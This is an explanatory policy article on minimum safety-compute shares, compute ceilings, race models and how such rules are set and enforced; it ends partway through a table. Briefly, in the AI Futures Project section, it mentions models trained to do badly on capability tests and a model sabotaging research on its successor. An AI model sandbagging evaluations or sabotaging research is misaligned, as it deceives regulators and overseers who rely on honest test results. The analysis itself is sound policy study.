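# Central and local rules on safety spending and compute for AI developers

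## What a rule on safety spending or compute is, and who can set and enforce it

A rule on safety spending or compute is a numerical requirement on how an artificial intelligence (AI) company divides its resources. It may set a minimum for work on safety (a safety floor) or a maximum for some other use of computing power (a compute ceiling). It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten such companies in the United States. A government could impose such a rule, a group of governments could agree on one, or developers could adopt one themselves.

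Suppose a developer runs 100,000 identical chips. It uses 50,000 to build stronger models, 5,000 to study how to keep those models from doing serious harm, and 45,000 to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts its economic model of this choice from these proportions. If a regulator then requires 10 percent for safety, the developer has to find another 5,000 chips. The rule sets only the share for safety, so the developer can take those chips from serving customers or from building stronger models.

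### One pool of chips, three uses

Compute is the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. Capability research makes models more capable through training runs and the experiments that come before them. Safety research is work to make models less likely to cause serious harm. Customer compute is the computing power used to run finished models for outside users.

All three draw on the same hardware. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" in the registration statement that it filed in October 2026 ahead of a share sale, as Gan reports. If *x*, *s* and *i* are the shares of capability research, safety research and customers, then

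*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

and a floor that lifts *s* from 0.05 to 0.10 takes 0.05 out of *x* + *i*. It matters a good deal which of the two shrinks. In Gan's model, if customers give up the chips, every stronger model still arrives on its old date and the customers get less service. If capability research gives them up, stronger models arrive later. Safety researchers then have more time before each one, but the company also spends longer at each level of risk along the way, and customers wait longer for better models. So a safety floor alone need not slow anything down. A regulator that wants slower progress at the frontier has to limit *x* as well.

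Compute is harder to move between uses in practice than in the equation. Anthropic warns in its filing that if its needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits it poorly, so some of the chips that a rule takes out of training might go unused.

The 50/5/45 split is Gan's assumption, not a measurement, and Anthropic's accounts look rather different. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of it on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. The only figure for safety is a rough one from Anthropic, which put it at about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, based on what Gan calls best-effort labels. Six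 percent of research compute is less than 6 percent of total compute, so a rule that sets a minimum percentage for safety must state what it is a percentage of, even if everyone agrees on what counts as safety work.

### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

Engineers measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations in it. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. People often confuse this count with a chip's speed, in operations per second, because the abbreviations are nearly identical. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, 10,000 chips need about 116 days to carry out 10²⁶ operations, or about 28 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $83 million.

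The choice of unit changes whom a rule covers. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that did not become law, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, critics objected that compute gets cheaper every year, so the bill would come to cover many models well behind the frontier. A later amendment added the condition that training cost at least $100 million. A run slightly larger than the one in the example would have met the compute condition but not the cost condition. As compute gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train a model above a fixed number of operations, but it takes a larger model to reach a fixed cost.

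The difference is even wider for a safety floor. A company can meet a floor in money by hiring researchers or paying for outside work, but it can meet a floor in compute only with chips, which are of little help to a safety team that is short of people. The price of compute also varies within a single company. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys most of its capacity well ahead and, when demand exceeds it, buys short-term compute at a higher price per unit. Equal amounts of spending can therefore buy it different amounts of hardware.

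Gan cites one precedent based on money and one based on compute. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledged in 2023 that over four years it would use 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date for work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The words "to date" make this a fixed quantity, so its share of the company's compute shrinks as the company buys more chips. Growth can be fast. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. If the hardware itself doubles every six months, as Gan's model assumes, then after half a year a constant 5 percent share covers twice as many chips, while a fixed number of chips falls to half its original share.

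Compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models because those are easy to copy and share and chips are not, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Suppliers can refuse access to the hardware, and its use is easy to measure. These advantages apply to a developer's total compute, but much less to how that compute is divided between safety and capability research. Gan notes that a cloud company can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and some honest safety work also makes models more capable.

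A rule that sets a share of a company's total compute has to apply to the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law in general should apply to firms, covering a firm once its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes some amount. A floor or ceiling on the leading developers would not cover the chips that others use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

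### The fiscal rule as a model

Governments have long used fiscal rules, which are numerical limits on budget totals, set in advance to bind later decisions. Economists have studied how these rules work. The simplest is a deficit limit, which might allow spending to exceed revenue in any year by no more than 3 percent of national income.

A government limits its own spending because it is tempted to overspend. While in office, it gets the credit for what it spends and leaves much of the bill to its successors, so each year it spends more than it would have approved beforehand. A limit commits it to spending less but also makes it less flexible. A recession or a war can make more borrowing sensible, and the government of the day knows better than whoever wrote the rule how bad things are. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2012) describes the design problem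 as a trade-off between committing the government not to overspend and leaving it free to react to shocks that only it observes.

An example with invented numbers shows why no single limit suits both ordinary and bad years. Suppose the right deficit is 2 percent in an ordinary year and 5 percent in a bad one, but the government is tempted to add 2 points to each. Without a rule, it runs deficits of 4 and 7 percent. A limit of 3 percent brings the ordinary year's deficit close to the right level, but leaves the bad year's 2 points too low. A limit of 5 percent gives the right deficit in the bad year but leaves the ordinary year's at 4 percent. A rule with separate limits of 2 and 5 percent works if an outsider can tell the two kinds of year apart. If only the government can, it will report a bad year whenever it wants to run a 4 percent deficit.

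Much of this applies to an AI developer. The company faces the same temptation, since it may sincerely plan next year's safety work and then give the chips to a training run when a rival's release is a month away. It also has private knowledge, such as whether its safety team has experiments ready for 5,000 more chips, or whether a test last week turned up something that calls for 20,000. A floor on safety compute is less restrictive than a deficit limit, because the company may always exceed it when the need is real. But if the team has nothing useful to run, the company must waste the chips or rename existing work as safety work, which is known as relabelling. A ceiling on capability research is inflexible in a different way, because it applies even when the developer has good private reasons to think the next model is safe.

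The comparison with government deficits is weak in other respects. A government that overspends mostly burdens later taxpayers in its own country, who are at least its constituents. A developer that neglects safety puts people outside the company at risk, so it has less reason than a government to want to be bound by a rule. A deficit is also much easier to measure, because it is a sum of money in public accounts. Measuring safety compute requires a judgement about what a piece of work is for, and according to Anthropic's filing, as Gan quotes it, the company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

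### Setting a rule and enforcing it

One body may set a limit while another, or nobody, checks it and punishes breaches. The deficit example left this out by assuming that a limit holds once it is written down. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a gap in enforcement in a proposed US federal framework. Developers would have to let CAISI, the federal government's centre for testing AI, evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, the evaluation would be compulsory but would not hold any developer back.

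A central authority can both set and enforce a rule. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

A government can also set the numbers and leave the checking to people working inside the company. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the US government require, for example, 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Outside auditors working inside each developer would check the split. The government would still impose the penalties, so only part of the enforcement would be local.

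Under SB 1047, each developer would have written its own safety plan within the bill's requirements and would have owed a duty of reasonable care. California's attorney general could have sought damages if a breach led to mass casualties or to more than $500 million in damage.

Lastly, a developer can set and enforce its own rule, as Anthropic did with its responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the policy as a promise to stop building models if their capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* reports that Anthropic has since relaxed it. A company that can rewrite its own limit has made very little commitment. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had the same form, though OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* now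 says that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules.

| | A public authority enforces | Enforcement is local, inside the firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A central authority sets the rule** | EU AI Act: developers report serious incidents to the AI Office | AI Futures Project's proposal: government sets compute shares, auditors inside the firm check them |
| **The developer sets the rule** | SB 1047 (not enacted): developer writes a safety plan, attorney general can sue | Anthropic's responsible scaling policy: the company wrote it, applied it and later loosened it |

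Of these four, only the AI Futures Project's proposal would set fixed shares for dividing a developer's compute. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for internal controls and independent auditors but sets aside no compute for safety research, as Gan observes.

### Two meanings of "local"

In the table, local enforcement happens inside the firm. In a federal system, "local" more often refers to lower governments, such as American states or the national authorities of EU member countries. In the United States, it is disputed whether states may act at all. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the federal government as having actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

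State agencies and developers differ enough as local enforcers that evidence about one reveals little about the other. A state agency has legal powers and a public mandate. It may go easy on a large local employer, but it does not keep the money the employer saves. Its likely weakness is knowing too little about what happens inside the company. A developer knows its own operations better than any inspector and pays for compliance out of its own budget. The record of states and national authorities enforcing central rules in older industries is therefore evidence of how public bodies behave under local pressure, but it cannot settle whether a company will report its own breach. That question requires evidence on self-reporting and on auditors who depend on the audited company for fees or access.

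AI developers have begun to produce a little of the second sort. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute. It also announces a plan to let embedded evaluators verify such figures. These evaluators are outside assessors with access like that of the company's own risk staff. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provided an early test of outside access with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

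## Deciding whether a common rule is needed

A rule makes sense only if developers would otherwise spend too little on safety. There are two reasons to think they would. A company whose model causes a catastrophe bears only part of the damage, and other people bear the rest. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals may also lose its lead over them.

### One developer declines, two would accept

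Suppose a developer can move 1,000 chips from capability research to safety research for a year, which would cut the expected harm from its models by $3 billion. Of that harm, $1 billion would have fallen on the developer and $2 billion on everyone else. But the move would also delay the developer's next model and send some customers to a rival, at a cost to the developer of $2 billion. The developer declines because it would lose more than it gained. Society would have gained, because the move would have avoided $3 billion of harm at a cost of at most $2 billion, and less if the rival picked up the lost business.

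Now suppose the rival has to move a unit too. Neither company falls behind the other, so each loses only 0.5, mostly because revenue from its next model comes later. Each still gains 1 from the lower risk of its own models. Both end up 0.5 better off, so both accept.

Accepting a rule is easier than keeping to it. A further assumption is that when only one company moves its unit, the other gains 1.5 from the resulting lead. The table lists the developer's result first and the rival's second. For each company, it includes harm only from that company's own models.

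| | Rival moves a unit to safety | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer moves a unit to safety** | +0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1.5 |
| **Developer does not** | +1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

The developer does better by leaving its unit in capability research, whatever the rival does. It gets 1.5 instead of 0.5 if the rival moves its unit, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival does not. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if both companies sincerely prefer that both move, exchanging promises may not achieve it, because each gains by breaking its promise if nobody checks.

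Whether a developer wants a rule depends on how much of the harm falls on it. If it bore more than 2 of the 3, it would move the unit without a rule. If it bore less than 0.5, it would oppose even a rule that also bound its rival, although moving both units would cut expected harm by 6 at a cost of 1. Developers' consent is therefore a poor guide to how strict a rule should be.

### What the race models assume and find

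The numbers above are invented. Economists and philosophers have built fuller models of the same situation, and these show which assumptions the argument needs.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later work builds on, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

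Take the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when gain and loss balance:

*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

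or full safety where that comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team case with *μ* and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67 percent when both teams know each other's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. This result does not settle whether developers should have to disclose their progress, because the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms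 that can watch each other and change speed at any time, and in that model secrecy makes the race more dangerous. The longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break a mutual slowdown.

The models give different results for how the number of competitors affects safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition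 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, finds the opposite. In its model, players compete for a prize through an activity that threatens all of them once it passes an unknown threshold. Extra players make the others less reckless, but the danger comes from having at least two. A policy of merging developers would depend on which paper is right, but a spending rule for existing developers would not, because two competitors are enough to cause the problem in both papers.

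Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues warn that, with few firms, a ceiling on a developer's total compute could make its models more dangerous, while a ceiling on capability research alone would not. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, some of the extra resources may go to safety.

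### How large the gain from a common rule might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race. Three developers each start with the familiar 50/5/45 split between capability research, safety and customers. Each chooses a constant research share for a takeoff period, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all three have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves the odds of winning it.

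Gan measures danger as a hazard, a monthly rate of catastrophe that adds up over time. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent. A developer will accept one more month of delay only if that month removes enough hazard. For the three developers acting together, 0.25 percent is enough, which is the monthly rate at which they discount later income. For one developer on its own, the month has to remove

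*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the discount rate, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three developers, *r* at 0.25 percent, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, this comes to about 8.3 percent. Of that, 0.75 comes from discounting by a company that counts only a third of the hazard it creates, the same fraction as in the two-developer example. The other 7.5 comes from the prize. A racing developer therefore turns down a great many months of delay that all three would accept together.

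The next table gives the results. In the second row, one developer cuts its research to the share that would be best for all three, while its rivals respond as they like.

| | Capability research, share of compute | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer at 0.06% | 35% at the other two | about 20 months at the other two | 57% |
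| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one company thus achieves about 27 percent of what the same restraint achieves when it binds all three. Even a common rule that allows only a year's delay achieves more than one company's restraint.

The 75 percent and the 18 months come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing developers would put exactly 50 percent into research. The calculation therefore assumes a race, rather than predicting one, and works out how strong the pull of the prize must be to sustain it. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making real progress in the extra months. Without that progress,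 delay only keeps the world exposed to dangerous systems for longer, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

In this model, a safety floor alone reduces risk much less than a limit on research does. When Gan imposes a 10 percent safety share on all three developers, they raise capability research from 50 to 59 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. At a 25 percent safety share, they raise research to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers, and the risk falls to 53.6 percent. Gan's developers can do this because their payoff doesn't include revenue from customers. A real company needs revenue to pay its bills and would find it much harder to offset the floor, so the model probably overstates how much developers would do so.

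Other measures could also weaken the race. If each developer had to count all the harm its own research adds, as it might under complete liability, the risk in Gan's main case would fall to 33 percent. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, it would fall to 12 percent. If every capability finding were published immediately, no company could get ahead, and all would move at the same pace as under the common rule. But Gan points out that real publication comes late, leaves out some private research and reaches foreign rivals. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

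### When developers might slow down without a rule

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and a risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so if the risk is high, they slow down without government intervention. If the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm slows down if it expects the other to and races if it does not, so either outcome can persist. In that middle range, a common rule would mainly need to assure each firm that the other will slow down too, without having to force either one.

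Firms that slow down out of self-interest may still do so very late. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop development for good and see at once when a rival stops. Neither firm continues past the point where the disaster rate equals the proportional gain in profit from further development. If, to use invented figures, another month of development raises profit by 4 percent, the firms may continue until the risk reaches 4 percent a month, or about 38 percent over a year. They weigh the profits they could gain against the profits they could lose, but not the harm to people outside the company.

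Even that limit depends on each firm seeing what its rival does. If each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm has too little trust that its rival is the kind that would ever stop.

### What the developers have done on their own

Developers know their own work better than a regulator does, which is one reason to let them decide their own safety spending and compute. Another is that government intervention might mainly protect incumbents and their profits, as some critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh fear. The companies' own promises are the best evidence on whether leaving these decisions to developers could work.

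OpenAI's pledge of compute for safety research is the easiest to judge because it specified an amount. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on controlling very advanced AI, and pledged 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then to this work over four years. Both leaders had resigned by May 2024. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the compute.

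According to Quartz, which summarised Fortune's reporting, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent. One person said the company had never made clear whether it meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". The team would get four times as much in any one year under the first reading as under the second.

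The sources are unnamed, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. The company might have kept its word. It had dedicated the compute to the problem, with the new team as its "chief basic research bet", and said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could in principle have spent the 20 percent elsewhere in the company while the team went short. If the terms were as vague as Fortune's source described, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it kept the promise.

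Anthropic's responsible scaling policy contained a different kind of promise: to pause if the danger became great enough. The company removed that promise in 2026, which the AI Now Institute attributed to competition with other developers. The promise was like a developer in the two-developer example offering to move its unit alone, at a loss of 1.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the difficulty that January at the World Economic Forum, in remarks that Fudenberg and Koh quote. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had just said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Both men were describing companies that would accept the +0.5 in the table's top-left cell but feared the −1 beside it. They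 may have had other reasons for saying so in public, since a company gives up nothing by offering to pause on a condition it does not expect its rivals to meet.

In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh report. Between July and November 2026, developers also voluntarily paused some of their work and moved staff and compute to safety. These steps count against the most pessimistic version of the race argument, in which no company ever slows down. They fit the finding that firms hold back when the danger to themselves looks high. But a company can end a voluntary pause on its own, and a temporary pause does not commit it to any later division of its compute.

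Rivals also may not slow down when one developer does. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as the University of Chicago describes it, competitors slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the prize. If one of three developers slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than three times the rest of what each company has at stake. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With four developers, the prize must be more than eight times the rest of what each has at stake.

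*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) makes the best theoretical case for voluntary commitments. In its model, developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and either the other developers or an institution punishes signatories who break it. This leads to good outcomes in every version of a short race that the paper considers, whereas punishing all risk-taking, whether or not the developer signed, sometimes does harm. The result supports letting companies choose whether to join, but someone still has to punish those who break the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, made promises that they could drop or rewrite themselves.

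Developers that want to bind each other would also have to consider competition law, because an agreement between rivals to slow their research can look like a cartel. Gan notes that, under its guidance, the US Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting case by case, and argues for treating a safety standard differently from an agreement on prices or output. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, but it may raise the same concern because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards.

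### How a weak floor can lower safety

Even if developers' own promises are unreliable, a modest legal minimum can make AI products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with an economic model of two companies. An upstream company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a downstream specialist adapts it for customers such as hospitals or law firms. The upstream company moves first and gives the product some level of performance and safety. The specialist can then add to both. The product earns more the better it performs and the safer it is, and the two companies share the revenue.

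In the simplest example, the upstream company and the specialist split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 1 of revenue, and adding an amount *x* of safety costs *x*². Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. The upstream company receives half of the 0.5 in revenue from safety and spends 0.25², which leaves it 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. This rule lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the upstream company now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.4 whatever it starts from. If the upstream company does no safety work, it still gets half of 0.4, which is 0.2, and spends nothing. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned without the rule, so it stops doing safety work. The specialist then has to do all the work and does only what the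 law requires. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak downstream floor lowers safety whenever costs rise in this way and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule.

A rule that binds both companies can reverse the result if its minimum safety levels are high enough. Suppose it requires the upstream company to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Each company then contributes 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5, so it keeps 0.25, up from 0.1875. Safety also doubles. Without the rule, neither company would contribute this much, because each would leave the work to the other.

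Low safety floors on both companies can still backfire. If the floor is 0.1 for the upstream company and 0.45 for the final product, the upstream company drops from 0.25, the level it chose without a floor, to 0.1, and the product ends up at 0.45. In this example, an upstream floor of at least 0.25 would prevent this. A floor on the upstream company alone never backfires in the model.

Frontier developers are the upstream companies, so a rule that binds them avoids the main danger. That danger is greater if a government regulates only the hospitals, banks and software firms that use AI models. The theoretical model is less suited to harms that fall on outsiders, because it includes safety only as a quality that customers pay for, such as the reliability of a medical assistant.

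If a floor for frontier developers were set too low, it would be more likely to have no effect than to do harm. The upstream company in the example cuts back because the law forces someone else to make up the difference, but no frontier developer has a duty to make up for another's neglect. If Anthropic's rough figure of 6 percent of research compute is right, a floor of 5 percent on the same measure would not change its spending.

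## Choosing what the rule limits

A regulator that has decided on a common rule still has to choose what to limit. It wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. It can set a limit on that risk and rely on outside assessors to estimate it, or it can limit something easier to observe, such as money or chips. The drawback of the second option is that a developer may move its money and chips around without becoming any safer.

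### Seven candidates

In the last column of the table, "insiders" are people with access to the developer's own systems, whether employees or outside auditors.

| What the rule sets | What it changes | What an enforcer must observe | How to comply without more safety | Local enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety money | Budgets for staff, grants and equipment | The purpose of each payment | Rename existing jobs as safety jobs | A state can audit the accounts, but only insiders can check the work |
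| Minimum safety compute | Chips for safety teams | The purpose of each job on the chips | Relabel capability experiments, or run useless jobs | Needs insiders |
| Minimum customer compute | Chips left over for all research | Whether outside users really get the output | Have an outside firm generate training data | Cloud companies can help, because they can tell training from serving users |
| Maximum compute for training or research | The size of one training run, or the pace of all capability research | Operations in the run, or the purpose of all research | Use better algorithms, or move work outside the definition | A state can check one large run from suppliers' records, but total research needs insiders |
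| Minimum age of models used in AI research | How much AI speeds up AI research | Which model did which work | Describe research as testing or monitoring | Needs insiders |
| Maximum risk | Anything that affects the risk estimate | The probability of catastrophe | Persuade the assessors | Weak, because assessors in different places may disagree |
| Tax or subsidy | The price of compute or of safety work | The amount to tax or subsidise | Pay the tax and carry on, or claim for work already planned | A tax office can run it, but states may compete by lowering rates |

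The quantities that are easiest to check are often poor measures of danger. Suppliers' records can reveal a large training run, for example, but each year the size of the run becomes a less reliable measure of what the model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer limited to 10²⁶ operations could, after three years, train a model that would have required 16 times as many operations when the limit was set.

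People also disagree about what to count. Most estimates cover only the final main training run, leaving out test runs and fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The article recommends using a compute number to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself.

Local enforcement is most reliable where two competent inspectors would reach the same answer. They would probably agree on how many chips a company has, but might well disagree on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. If each state appointed its own risk assessors, a developer could move its riskiest work to the state with the most lenient ones. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal assumes federal enforcement, but says that state governments or agreements between companies might be enough for some of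 its options.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

The proposal has four options: a pause, minimum shares of compute, a minimum age for models used in research, and a risk ceiling. The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, because it is the simplest, and work towards the risk ceiling, which it considers the best if done well. It advises governments to pick only one of the minimum shares and the minimum age.

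Under a pause, developers would temporarily stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. A government could require this by allowing chips to be used only to serve customers. An auditor would then only have to check that no chips were doing anything else. But a company could still prepare training data for use after the pause, and its engineers could find cheaper ways to run existing models. The pause would also stop any safety research that needs chips, and exempting that research would bring back the problem of distinguishing it from capability research. The AI Futures Project treats the pause as a stopgap until the government can put another option in place.

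A minimum-share rule would require each developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. For the developer with 100,000 chips, capability research would fall from 50,000 chips to 5,000, and safety research would rise from 5,000 to 25,000. The safety share would start lower, at perhaps 5 percent, so that little would go wrong if a company secretly used all of it for capability research. Developers would have to publish their safety research, so auditors would not have to judge the purpose of every experiment.

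The customer share also has a loophole. An outside firm could pay to run the developer's model, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back to the developer. All of that compute would count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers' use of their models.

The government would also test each developer's models, including unreleased ones, and change the shares if progress was too fast or too slow. Developers might then train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for instance by fine-tuning a model on research tasks to see what it can really do.

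A developer that keeps to the shares can still speed up by buying more chips, because its 5 percent is then a share of a larger total. A limit on the number of chips would prevent this, but the government would have to revise it as hardware improved.

A rule could bar developers from using a model in their own AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. A company that finished a model in January could sell it immediately, but its own researchers couldn't use it until October. This would slow the feedback in which each model helps to build the next. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research on its successor.

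The faster models improve, the more the lag holds a developer back. If they improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research therefore have less reason to oppose the lag. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which is hard when the same model fixes bugs in both a training program and a customer website. Exceptions for testing, monitoring or safety research would make the rule less burdensome but easier to evade.

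A risk ceiling would bar any developer from running more than, for example, a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe in any month. Several outside organisations, with the same access as employees, would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average, using the same weights for every company. A company above the ceiling could slow down, withdraw a model that had misbehaved, monitor its models more closely, or switch to safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient. A company could also move faster whenever it had strong evidence that doing so was safe.

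The AI Futures Project's main objection to constant shares, one of its own options, is that developers gain most of the extra time while their models are still fairly weak. It would rather they gained it later, when each step is more dangerous and stronger models can help with safety research. Its nine-month lag option does better because it slows progress more at high capability levels, but the project still ranks it below a well-run risk ceiling.

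The main concern it raises about the risk ceiling is that the rule depends entirely on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates. A government that wanted to punish a company could press them for a high one, and nobody could prove that the estimate was biased. A company might also bribe officials to overlook a breach of a compute rule, but the misuse of chips would be easier to prove. The risk ceiling also gives companies little reason to fund safety research that produces results only years later, and it can leave out the danger that a competitor will steal or copy a model.

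### Six rules in one model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) puts six versions of these rules into one model, which starts from the same 18-month takeoff period as the race model. Gan tunes the rules so that no AI model arrives more than about a year late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. The safety floor alone causes no delay, since it takes chips only from customers.

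The table gives the probability of catastrophe under each rule. At full speed, the probability is 75 percent. The main case assumes that a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The other columns change that assumption.

| | Main case | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff | Half of early safety knowledge is lost by the end |
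|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% | 12% | 28% |
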